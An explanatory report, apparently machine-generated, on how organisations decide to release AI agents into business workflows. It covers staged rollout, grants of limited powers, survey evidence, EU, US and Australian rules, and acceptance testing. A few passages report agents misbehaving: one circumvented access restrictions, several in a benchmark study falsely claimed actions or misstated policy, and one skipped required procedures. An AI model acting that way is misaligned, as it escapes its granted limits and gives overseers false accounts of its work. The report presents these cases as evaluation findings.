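# Release criteria and lifecycle evaluation for AI systems in business use

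## What is decided when an AI system is released into a business workflow?

Companies, hospitals and public offices now give AI systems parts of their routine work, such as reading invoices, sorting insurance claims, answering customers and changing code. Before such a system handles real cases, an accountable person or body must make a release decision, which allows a particular version of the system to do particular work under stated limits. The organisation that uses the system in its own work is the deployer, and the one that developed or supplies it is the provider. Many of these systems are agents, which produce text and also act through software tools, for example to look up a record, send a message or make a payment.

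A hypothetical company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An agent reads each invoice, matches it to the purchase order, and either proposes a payment to a clerk or makes the payment itself. Before anybody checks its work, its ordinary error rate is 3%, or 300 invoices a month, about 14 every working day. An ordinary error is a match to the wrong order or a missed discount, and it takes somebody an hour and perhaps an awkward phone call to fix. A serious error is a payment to the wrong party, for instance to a fraudster who sent an invoice with altered bank details, and the company may never recover the money. The company has to count serious errors separately because it can't infer their frequency from the 3%. An agent with that ordinary error rate might misdirect three payments a month or one in three years.

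### The system and the model

The release covers the AI model, its written instructions, the supplier file and order database it reads, the tools it uses, the permissions on those tools, and the clerks who review the results. A change in any of the other parts can change what happens to an invoice even if the model stays the same. For example, even a very capable model will send money to closed accounts if the supplier file is out of date. Limiting the model to read-only access to the payment system prevents it from misdirecting payments, even if the model is mediocre.

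A provider that publishes a model has made a different decision, roughly that the model is acceptable to offer at all, across uses that nobody can list in advance. It has not seen this company's suppliers, the forgeries they attract, or how carefully the clerks read at the end of the month. A bank or hospital can use the provider's test results as evidence, but it cannot adopt the provider's decision as its own. A better model also does not guarantee a better system. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some teams keep an old model running beside its successor because the newer one broke workflows built around the old one's behaviour. In 17 of the 20 deployments the paper examined through interviews, the team had written its own software around the model, which makes the company partly its own provider.

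*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides oversight work between developers and deployers along similar lines, separately from their legal duties. Developers of agents should build the mechanisms by which an agent pauses and asks for human input. Deployers should choose forms of oversight that suit their setting and the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

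### From purpose to retirement

The company first writes down the invoice agent's purpose, specifying which invoices, suppliers and currencies it will handle and what it must never do. A purpose as vague as "help the accounts department" would give the testers nothing to test against. The company also sets the release criteria, the conditions the agent must meet before release, at this stage. If it waited for the test results, it would be tempted to choose criteria that those results already met. It then tests the agent offline, without moving any money, on old invoices whose correct handling it already knows, probably with some forged ones mixed in.

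In shadow mode, the agent processes today's invoices, but its outputs have no effect. Clerks do the job as before, and the company compares the two sets of results. This can reveal changes that old invoices could not, such as a new layout a supplier adopted last week. It reveals very little about how clerks will behave once they have an agent to rely on. A pilot reveals some of that, because the agent now does real work on a limited scale, say 500 invoices a month from twenty long-standing suppliers. It is harder to judge how far a good pilot supports wider use.

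In a staged rollout, the company expands the agent's work in steps, with more suppliers, larger sums or less review. It checks the agent at each step and keeps a way to return to the earlier version or to manual work. Full use begins when the agent has its whole planned scope. Testing continues after that because suppliers, fraud methods and the provider's model all change, and the company returns the system to an earlier stage if a change is large enough. At retirement, the company withdraws the agent's access to the payment system, keeps the records that auditors will want, and makes sure somebody still knows how to match an invoice by hand.

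Real projects are less orderly. Pan and colleagues' questionnaire grouped pilots, phased rollouts and limited releases for safety or security under a single answer. Some systems also stop well before full use. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment.

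### A grant of limited powers

Testers cannot examine an AI agent completely, so a plain yes or no does not suit the decision to release one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, because designers build agents to be flexible, and that thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. The paper proposes human supervision while the agent runs to make up for incomplete testing. Deployers can also limit the agent's powers, and a limit that the software enforces does not depend on anybody's attention.

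For the invoice agent, the choice might run through four grants:

| Grant | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read invoices and orders, report mismatches | Match and pay as before |
| Propose | Prepare the match and the payment | Approve every payment |
| Pay within limits | Pay invoices under 2,000 euros to suppliers whose bank details have not changed | Approve all other payments |
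| Pay broadly | Pay any invoice that it has matched | Watch, and intervene when something looks wrong |

People who approve each action before it takes effect are "in the loop", and people who watch and can intervene are "on the loop". All four rows could use the same model, but they differ in how many of its errors take effect before anyone has looked. Under "propose", all 300 monthly errors reach a clerk first. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 invoices fall within the limits of the third grant, and the agent is wrong equally often on small and large invoices. Then 180 errors a month take effect unseen and 120 still reach a clerk. The company may well accept that if the 180 are cheap to correct and the rule about bank details stops most misdirected payments. It might also withhold some powers at every level, such as editing a supplier's bank details.

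Limits of this kind do not dictate how the agent does the work. Lorica bases this distinction on a conversation with engineers at the ride-hailing company Lyft, which sends fraud and safety cases to people but does not prescribe every step the agent takes. One of the engineers warned that an overly scripted agent cannot handle situations its developers did not foresee. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Most published results of this sort come from vendors or the companies themselves, as Lorica points out, so they are better evidence of how firms arrange the work than of how well it goes.

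An agent's powers can also grow, and the Singapore document recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) supports doing this separately for each type of action, with permanent human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do wide damage. It cites a rule of thumb from a practitioner's article, which is to give the agent more autonomy over a type of action once people approve about 95% of its proposals unmodified. It notes that nobody measured this threshold, and the invoice example gives reason to doubt it. Even if clerks caught all 300 errors, they would approve 97% of the proposals unchanged and the agent would pass. The approval rate would be even higher if they missed some.

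### How organisations release agents now

The most detailed evidence on current practice comes from a study by Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and elsewhere, first posted in December 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and 6 with agents in final pilots. The agents handled work ranging from insurance claims to software repair. Their online survey of people who build agents drew 306 valid responses. Only 111 respondents stated what stage their system had reached, and the main survey results come from the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot.

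Among the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% reported that their agent runs at most ten steps before it needs input from its user, and 47% reported at most four. Prototypes and research systems more often had looser limits. The number of steps is a poor measure of risk, though. The invoice agent could read an invoice, find the order, compare the two, check the bank account and pay in five steps, so a ten-step limit would let it pay two suppliers before it had to stop. The question was also about input from the user, and in 40% of the deployed systems the main users are outside customers, who can't be assumed to supervise the agent.

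The interviews give more detail about what agents were allowed to do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. Three ran them in a sandbox, a copy of the environment where mistakes cannot reach live systems. One put its own software between the agent and the production tools. Another gave the agent the same access rights as the person using it, but reported that the agent could still get around those restrictions where tools and documents had conflicting permissions. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a workflow predefined by people, which is much more scripting than Lyft describes. For example, an AI agent used in insurance always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks.

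The study's abstract states that 74% of production agents depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure comes from a survey question that invited respondents to tick every method that gave them confidence in the system's output. Of the 31 who answered, 23 ticked some form of human checking, while 52% ticked evaluation by another AI model and 42% ticked fixed rules. Human checking was therefore the most common method, but the claim that teams relied mainly on it is an inference. Even if the 31 respondents had been a random sample, the true share using human checking could plausibly be anywhere between about 57% and 86%.

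Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 (75%) did not use a formal benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with known correct outputs. They relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The other five teams built their own benchmarks, four of them from material such as logs and support tickets. Teams had understandable reasons for not using benchmarks. In regulated fields, there was little public data, and collecting and labelling cases took months. In insurance, an agent's error might become apparent only later, through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. However, when a team learns mainly from live use, its customers or colleagues encounter errors before the team knows about them.

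These percentages are not rates for business as a whole. The researchers started with their own professional network, expanded from there, and advertised the survey through Berkeley events and social media. Every question about the systems was optional, so the number of responses drops from 86 to 60 or 31 on some questions. Respondents described the system they knew best or the one closest to production. Teams whose agents had failed are largely missing, so the study cannot show that tight limits made the others succeed. The data date from April to November 2025, several generations of models ago. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how teams approach deployment.

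None of the newer surveys repeats their questions, but several cover the same points. Formal testing looks more common in LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey of 1,340 people, in which 52% reported offline tests and 37% reported tests on live use. LangChain sells tools for testing agents, and 63% of its respondents work in technology, so its figures probably overstate how common testing is. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) provides an example of well-equipped testing, with 574 benchmark runs of a single analytics agent that serves tens of thousands of people a month.

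For human involvement there are usage data as well as surveys. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 73% of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. An AI model made those classifications without a view of the customers' wider systems, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures transfer poorly to paying suppliers. Even among software practitioners, step-by-step review is now a minority habit. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31% reviewed changes that way, 52% checked the result once the agent had finished, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. (The answers overlap.)

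Studies of the powers businesses give AI agents seem to conflict because they ask different questions. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, none of which reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. In the survey behind *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. By contrast, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI can act on its own. An organisation can restrict an agent's powers and still report that it acts on its own, for example if it lets the agent sort the post unattended but gives it no access to the bank account.

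*EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the accounting firm EY and Oxford Economics. Agents could initiate financial transactions at 21% of the organisations, and could make or approve material business decisions at 41%. So an agent that pays invoices by itself, as in the earlier example, is no longer rare, though most organisations have not gone that far. Some may be pulling back. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of organisations with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems on the basis of automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. However, such a steep fall in one month may reflect different respondents as much as any change of mind.

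In the EY survey, only 65% of leaders said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and only 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. In the previous year, 99% of leaders had seen at least one agent problem or near miss that required someone to step in, although EY did not ask how severe these were.

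## What do laws, regulators and standards ask for?

Few legal texts deal with the decision to release a system. Most list the work that should accompany it, such as testing, logging and appointing overseers. Which texts apply depends on the organisation's sector and the kind of decision its system makes. The company with the invoice agent could probably release it now in Paris or Chicago without showing anything to an AI regulator, though accounting and data protection law would still apply. A bank that used a similar agent to score loan applicants would have specific legal duties in the EU from December 2027. In the United States, it would have to obey banking and lending law, but the additional AI guidance is not enforceable.

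### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, deciding on public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, and pricing life or health insurance. Lawyers often call systems for these uses stand-alone systems. An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Systems that pay suppliers fall into neither group. Even in a listed field, a system can fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming files, and does not profile people.

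The Act gives providers most of the work before release and deployers most of the work afterwards. A company that builds a system for its own use, under its own name, counts as its provider as well as its deployer. A bank that wrote its own credit-scoring software around a purchased model would therefore probably have both sets of duties. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their agents this way.

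### What the Act requires before use

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Release criteria are therefore a legal requirement, but the provider chooses them.

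Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation includes test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically so that somebody can trace what it did. The provider must also give the deployer instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and known limits.

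Deployers that are public bodies, banks that score individuals, or insurers that price life or health cover must do their own assessment of how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must also describe who will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong.

A pilot may still be subject to these requirements. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes the definition of "testing in real-world conditions". Such testing counts as putting a system into service unless it meets the conditions of Article 57 or 60, which cover supervised test schemes and registered trials. A bank that scores 500 real applicants in a pilot without meeting those conditions has, on the face of it, put the system into service.

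### Overseers and deployers under the Act

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The amount of oversight needed depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

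Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe this provision as a duty on providers to enable that awareness. The duty is modest, and Article 14 leaves open the empirical question of whether awareness leads reviewers to catch more errors. The article sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

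*Article 26*, also from the European Commission, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them.

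During use, the deployer monitors the system and keeps its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months looks short for credit, since a bad loan may take a year or more to go wrong, and a bank would be wise to keep the logs longer. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The EY survey suggests that suspending use could be hard in practice, because about a third of leaders did not report being able to halt an agent immediately.

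Article 26 treats banks and other financial institutions as having met the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law.

Companies will have to prove that they did these things. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. It recommends documenting a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, how to escalate a problem, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An ordinary retention policy may not be enough either, because it may not cover the particular AI system's logs, or nobody may know how to retrieve them.

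Under *Article 72*, in the European Commission's current text, the provider must also set up a monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data after release and throughout the AI system's life, including data from deployers. The monitoring must let the provider check that the AI system still complies with the Act and, where relevant, must cover interactions with other AI systems. The provider writes the monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, so it has to decide what to monitor before anyone uses the system.

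Fines for breaching these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### New dates, and a softer duty on training

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into products to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

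The lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that providers would follow to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise and assess providers. Under the original Act, a binding template for the monitoring plan was due by February 2026. The amended Article 72 instead requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it.

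Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains how the new dates apply to existing systems. A stand-alone system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So a bank could buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years outside the high-risk requirements, provided nobody substantially modifies it. This gives businesses a reason to leave systems unchanged, which is odd because old systems get worse as their surroundings change. The strength of that incentive depends heavily on which changes count as substantial.

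One duty already applies to the invoice company because it covers every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. The original Article 4 required them to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. They now have to take measures that support its development, so the company must do something to train its clerks. Under the new text, however, nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

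### US bank guidance on models

American bank regulators have written about the release of models for much longer. Their current text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

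A "model" here is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, for instance of the chance that a borrower will default. The bank judges how material a model is from its purpose and its exposure (roughly, how much business depends on it). If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it material. A material model warrants much more rigorous work. The bank should also look at its models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

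Validation, the assessment of whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are, generally comes before first use. The guidance allows an exception when circumstances such as an urgent business need force the bank to start earlier. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This resembles the limited grants described for the invoice agent, except that the limits here compensate for missing evidence. The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation, so a bank could prolong an urgent exception.

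After release, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. It also monitors whether changes in clients, products or markets have made the model less reliable. Before using the model for something new, the bank should consider further analysis. These tasks also apply to models bought from a vendor. Even if the vendor withholds code and data, the bank should validate the product, or have an outside party do so, and keep monitoring it.

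The most useful idea in SR 26-2 for other industries is probably "effective challenge". It means that experts critically analyse a model from its development through to its monitoring. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation for their objections to bring about changes. At the invoice company, the engineer who built the agent has the expertise but lacks the independence. A junior auditor may be independent but unable to delay a launch that the finance director has announced. The guidance does not prescribe a separate validation department, because the regulators think the quality of a review depends more on its rigour than on the organisation chart.

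The regulators state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the SR 26-2 guidance, although they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor model management. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a traditional statistical credit score but not an agent that reads the whole credit file and writes a recommendation. The regulators say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance excludes.

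That left banks with little specific guidance on the systems they were most eager to deploy. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that regulators would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June, Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still had to confront the risks, even if regulators found definitive guidance impractical.

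### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a guide for its examiners, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current US government's term for AI in general, so the guide covers ordinary chatbots as well as agents. The OCC says the guide applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April principles already cover the others.

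The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

- Purpose concerns the actions the system may take, and has one component, defined purpose and permitted use.
- Risk concerns the consequences if an output or action is unfit, and also has one component, risk classification.
- Control concerns the prevention of unauthorised or unsafe actions, through human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity.
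- Oversight concerns who monitors the system and who answers for it, through governance, human review, performance monitoring and reporting.
- Resilience concerns detecting failures, containing them and recovering while essential work continues, through operational resilience and cybersecurity.
- Assurance concerns evidence that the controls still work, from testing, documentation, vendor risk management, and internal audit with independent challenge.

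Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the components in more detail. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may write down what an agent is and is not for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, such as the invoice agent's misdirected payments.

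The framework also distinguishes people in the loop from people on the loop, who need both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. By that standard, a clerk who watches completed payments but cannot stop the next one is not on the loop.

In an illustrative method, the OCC suggests sorting uses into risk tiers by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank hands over, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Whether a mistake can be reversed and how far the agent's permissions extend also matter. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Similarly, the invoice agent would become riskier as it moved from "propose" to "pay broadly", even though the model had not changed.

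This approach seems better suited to release decisions than the definition in SR 26-2, which depends on the technique and excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The OCC's rules-based payment agent can move money, so it matters that it would probably fall outside the April guidance.

Examiners may use the framework, but it creates no requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework's central principle is only that the intensity of a bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure. Still, banks that know what examiners may ask will presumably prepare answers, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers treat the framework as a guide to what examiners will consider.

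Examiners will ask many smaller banks a different set of questions. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published its own examiner questions, document lists and risk tiers in September.

### Public agencies, a management standard and the AI developers

Governments have written more direct instructions for their own offices. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. The assessment includes an independent review within the agency and a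 formal acceptance of the risk. If the vendor withholds the model and its data, the agency must test the system another way, such as by querying the service and examining the answers.

During use, the agency must monitor the system for declining performance and harmful effects, train its operators, and provide human oversight with a fail-safe for serious harm. People affected by a decision should have access to human review and appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, and the memorandum exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the officer certifies and tracks them. This is less strict on pilots than the EU's definition of real-world testing.

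The Australian government's AI technical standard, which its Digital Transformation Agency published in July 2025, covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. It comes closer than most of these texts to describing a release as a process. Under the standard, agencies define success measures at the design stage. When they deploy, they verify that the system is ready, roll it out in phases and prepare a way to roll it back. The standard marks each criterion as required or recommended, but it is written for government agencies and does not bind private companies.

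A company that wants to adopt a standard usually turns to ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews by which an organisation runs all its AI work. Its controls include testing, a deployment plan, requirements to meet before deployment, and monitoring afterwards. The organisation may leave out controls that do not apply to it if it explains why. Adoption is voluntary, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard. A certificate is evidence that the company has a method for making release decisions, but it does not show that the invoice agent matches invoices correctly.

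The newest commitments come from companies that develop AI. In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary and are part of an accord the companies signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have those standards to check against. If the audits produce public findings, a deployer could use them as evidence about its provider, but they would not cover the deployer's own supplier file or clerks.

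### The texts side by side

| Text | Before use | During use | Human overseers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, tests against preset thresholds, technical documentation, rights assessment by some deployers | Monitoring, logs for at least six months, suspension if a risk appears | Competent and trained, with authority to override and stop | Yes, with fines, from 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (in products) |
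| SR 26-2 | Validation, except in urgent need | Outcomes analysis and monitoring | Independent experts who challenge the model | No, and it excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC framework | Documented purpose and limits, risk classification, testing | Monitoring of averages and rare harms, plans for suspension and recovery | In or on the loop, depending on consequences | No, it is a resource for examiners |
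| M-25-21 | Realistic tests, impact assessment, independent review | Monitoring, human review and appeals | Trained operators and a fail-safe | Yes, for US federal agencies, with waivers |
| Australian technical standard | Success measures, readiness verification | Phased rollout, monitoring, rollback | Agencies design the oversight | For government agencies only |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Impact assessment, testing, deployment plan | Monitoring, internal audit, management review | The organisation assigns the roles | No, but companies can seek certification |
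| White House commitments | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | No rule for deployers' reviewers | No, six developers agreed to them |

### Flexible guidance or fixed requirements

The American bank regulators argue for flexibility mainly because the technology changes quickly. A detailed rule about agents from early 2025 would have described systems that few banks still use. The same result can also be acceptable in one workflow and disastrous in another, so no single legal limit would suit both. An ordinary error rate of 3% means some tedious phone calls for the invoice company, but among 10,000 applications for disability benefits it could mean 300 people wrongly refused in a month.

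Fixed requirements also depend on institutions that take years to build, whereas examiners can use a flexible text the day it is published. The EU had to postpone duties it had already written into law because the standards and supervisors were not ready. In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. They softened the training duty partly because of the burden on smaller firms.

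Supporters of fixed requirements can answer that rapid technical change is a poor reason to leave every requirement open. Keeping logs, naming an overseer with real authority and suspending a system that looks dangerous are sensible for any model. Apart from special rules for remote biometric identification, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not depend on a particular technology, and they fit an agent of 2026 about as well as the older systems their drafters had in mind. Rapid change is a much stronger argument against fixed technical tests than against duties like these.

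The harder objection to flexible guidance is that a company under pressure to launch can set criteria it expects to meet, so somebody outside the company needs the power to object. US bank examiners may have less of that power than before. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. She is concerned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks. If she is right, combining flexible guidance with limits on examiners is worse than having either alone.

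The EU's high-risk duties have not begun and the OCC's framework is a month old, so nobody can yet compare the error or accident rates they produce. Until then, it seems reasonable to judge the case for binding duties by who bears the loss. When the invoice agent pays the wrong party, the company that set its limits bears most of the damage, so it has a reason to set them carefully. When a credit agent wrongly refuses a loan, much of the loss falls on the applicant, who had no say in the release. The case for binding duties is much stronger there, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses roughly follows this distinction.

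### Who sets the passing mark

Even the binding texts set no maximum error rate for a business system and leave that limit to the organisation. Their figures cover other things, such as six months of logs, two people to confirm a biometric match and $30 billion in assets. Article 9 requires thresholds but lets the provider choose suitable ones. SR 26-2 refers to the bank's own "established performance thresholds". M-25-21 requires tests but sets no passing score, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that the company has set requirements and followed them.

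This is reasonable because the acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error does, the chance of correcting it and how well people did the job before. But a company can follow a text closely and still not know whether its system is good enough. Suppose one company sets its limit at 5% ordinary errors before testing and another sets it at 2%. Both document their reasons, appoint trained overseers, keep logs and invite independent experts to challenge the result. The invoice agent, with its 3% ordinary errors, would go into use only at the first company.

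## What should be tested before release?

Before either company can apply its limit of 5% or 2%, it has to decide which invoices to test, what counts as an error and how much to allow for chance. An acceptance test sets out these decisions for one system and one use. A public benchmark cannot replace it, because no benchmark contains the company's suppliers or payment rules. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a draft method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August for organisations that want to design their own tests.

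The company needs more than a good score on ordinary invoices. Rasa's *AI agent release criteria*, a guide from a vendor of agent software, distinguishes task evidence, control evidence and operational evidence. For the invoice agent, task evidence shows that it matched invoices correctly. Control evidence shows that something stopped it from taking forbidden actions, such as editing a supplier's bank details. Operational evidence shows what happens to the work when a tool fails or no clerk is available to approve payments.

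Rasa illustrates the difference with an invented travel assistant that completes 45 of 50 tasks. Two of the five failures are timeouts at the booking service, two are answers that cite the wrong policy, and one is a failure to establish who the customer was. A company might tolerate the timeouts in a pilot if customers had another way to book. It should probably block any action affected by the identity failure, but the 90% completion rate alone wouldn't show that.

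### The cases and the definition of success

The company first defines the population of cases, meaning every invoice the agent will handle under the powers it is about to receive. Under the "pay within limits" grant, the agent would pay 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly invoices by itself, so the error rate among those 6,000 matters most. For the other 4,000, the main test is whether the agent leaves the payment to a clerk. The definition document in *VITAL*, a framework for validating agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), also covers the permitted data sources, the prohibited actions, the points at which a person must take over, and any assumptions about human oversight. Testers later use the list of prohibited actions to decide what to try.

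The next step is to define success in writing. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), testers first record several facts about a run, then apply a rule, fixed in advance, to decide whether the run passes. The rule can require a correct result, the right procedure, adequate evidence and compliance with policy all at once.

One of their examples is an agent that audits hospital records to establish whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A correct "yes" is not enough. The agent must also find the patient's earlier blood values, use the right time window, apply the clinical standard and cite the entries that support its verdict. It can also answer that the data are insufficient. A comparable rule for the invoice agent might look like this:

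- Result: it chose the right order and the right amount.
- Procedure: it compared the bank account with the supplier file before it prepared the payment.
- Evidence: the order and delivery note it cited exist and support the match.
- Policy: it stayed within its payment limit and sent any mismatch to a clerk.

Testers who check only whether an agent completed its task can miss violations along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined three models from 2025 on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as a false statement about company policy or a claim to have done something the agent had not done. When the agent had to succeed without violations on four attempts in a row, no model completed more than 24% of the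 tasks. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, also judged most of these violations. Cao and colleagues analysed 131 of the cases by hand.

However, not every violation should stop a release. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, broke at least one required procedure in 48 of its 58 runs with a perfect score on a related benchmark. One of its frequent violations, found in 128 of 140 runs, was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which few companies would care about. It seems sensible to include in the success rule only those procedures whose violation could cost money or break the law, and to log violations of the others.

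### Samples, labels and thresholds

The company now draws 400 invoices at random from the past year's 120,000, so that busy periods and unusual suppliers appear in roughly their true proportions. It also assembles a separate set of difficult cases, such as forged invoices, duplicates and bad scans. It must report results for the two sets separately, because a combined error rate would not reflect any real month's work. Neither set should include invoices the engineers used while adjusting the agent's instructions.

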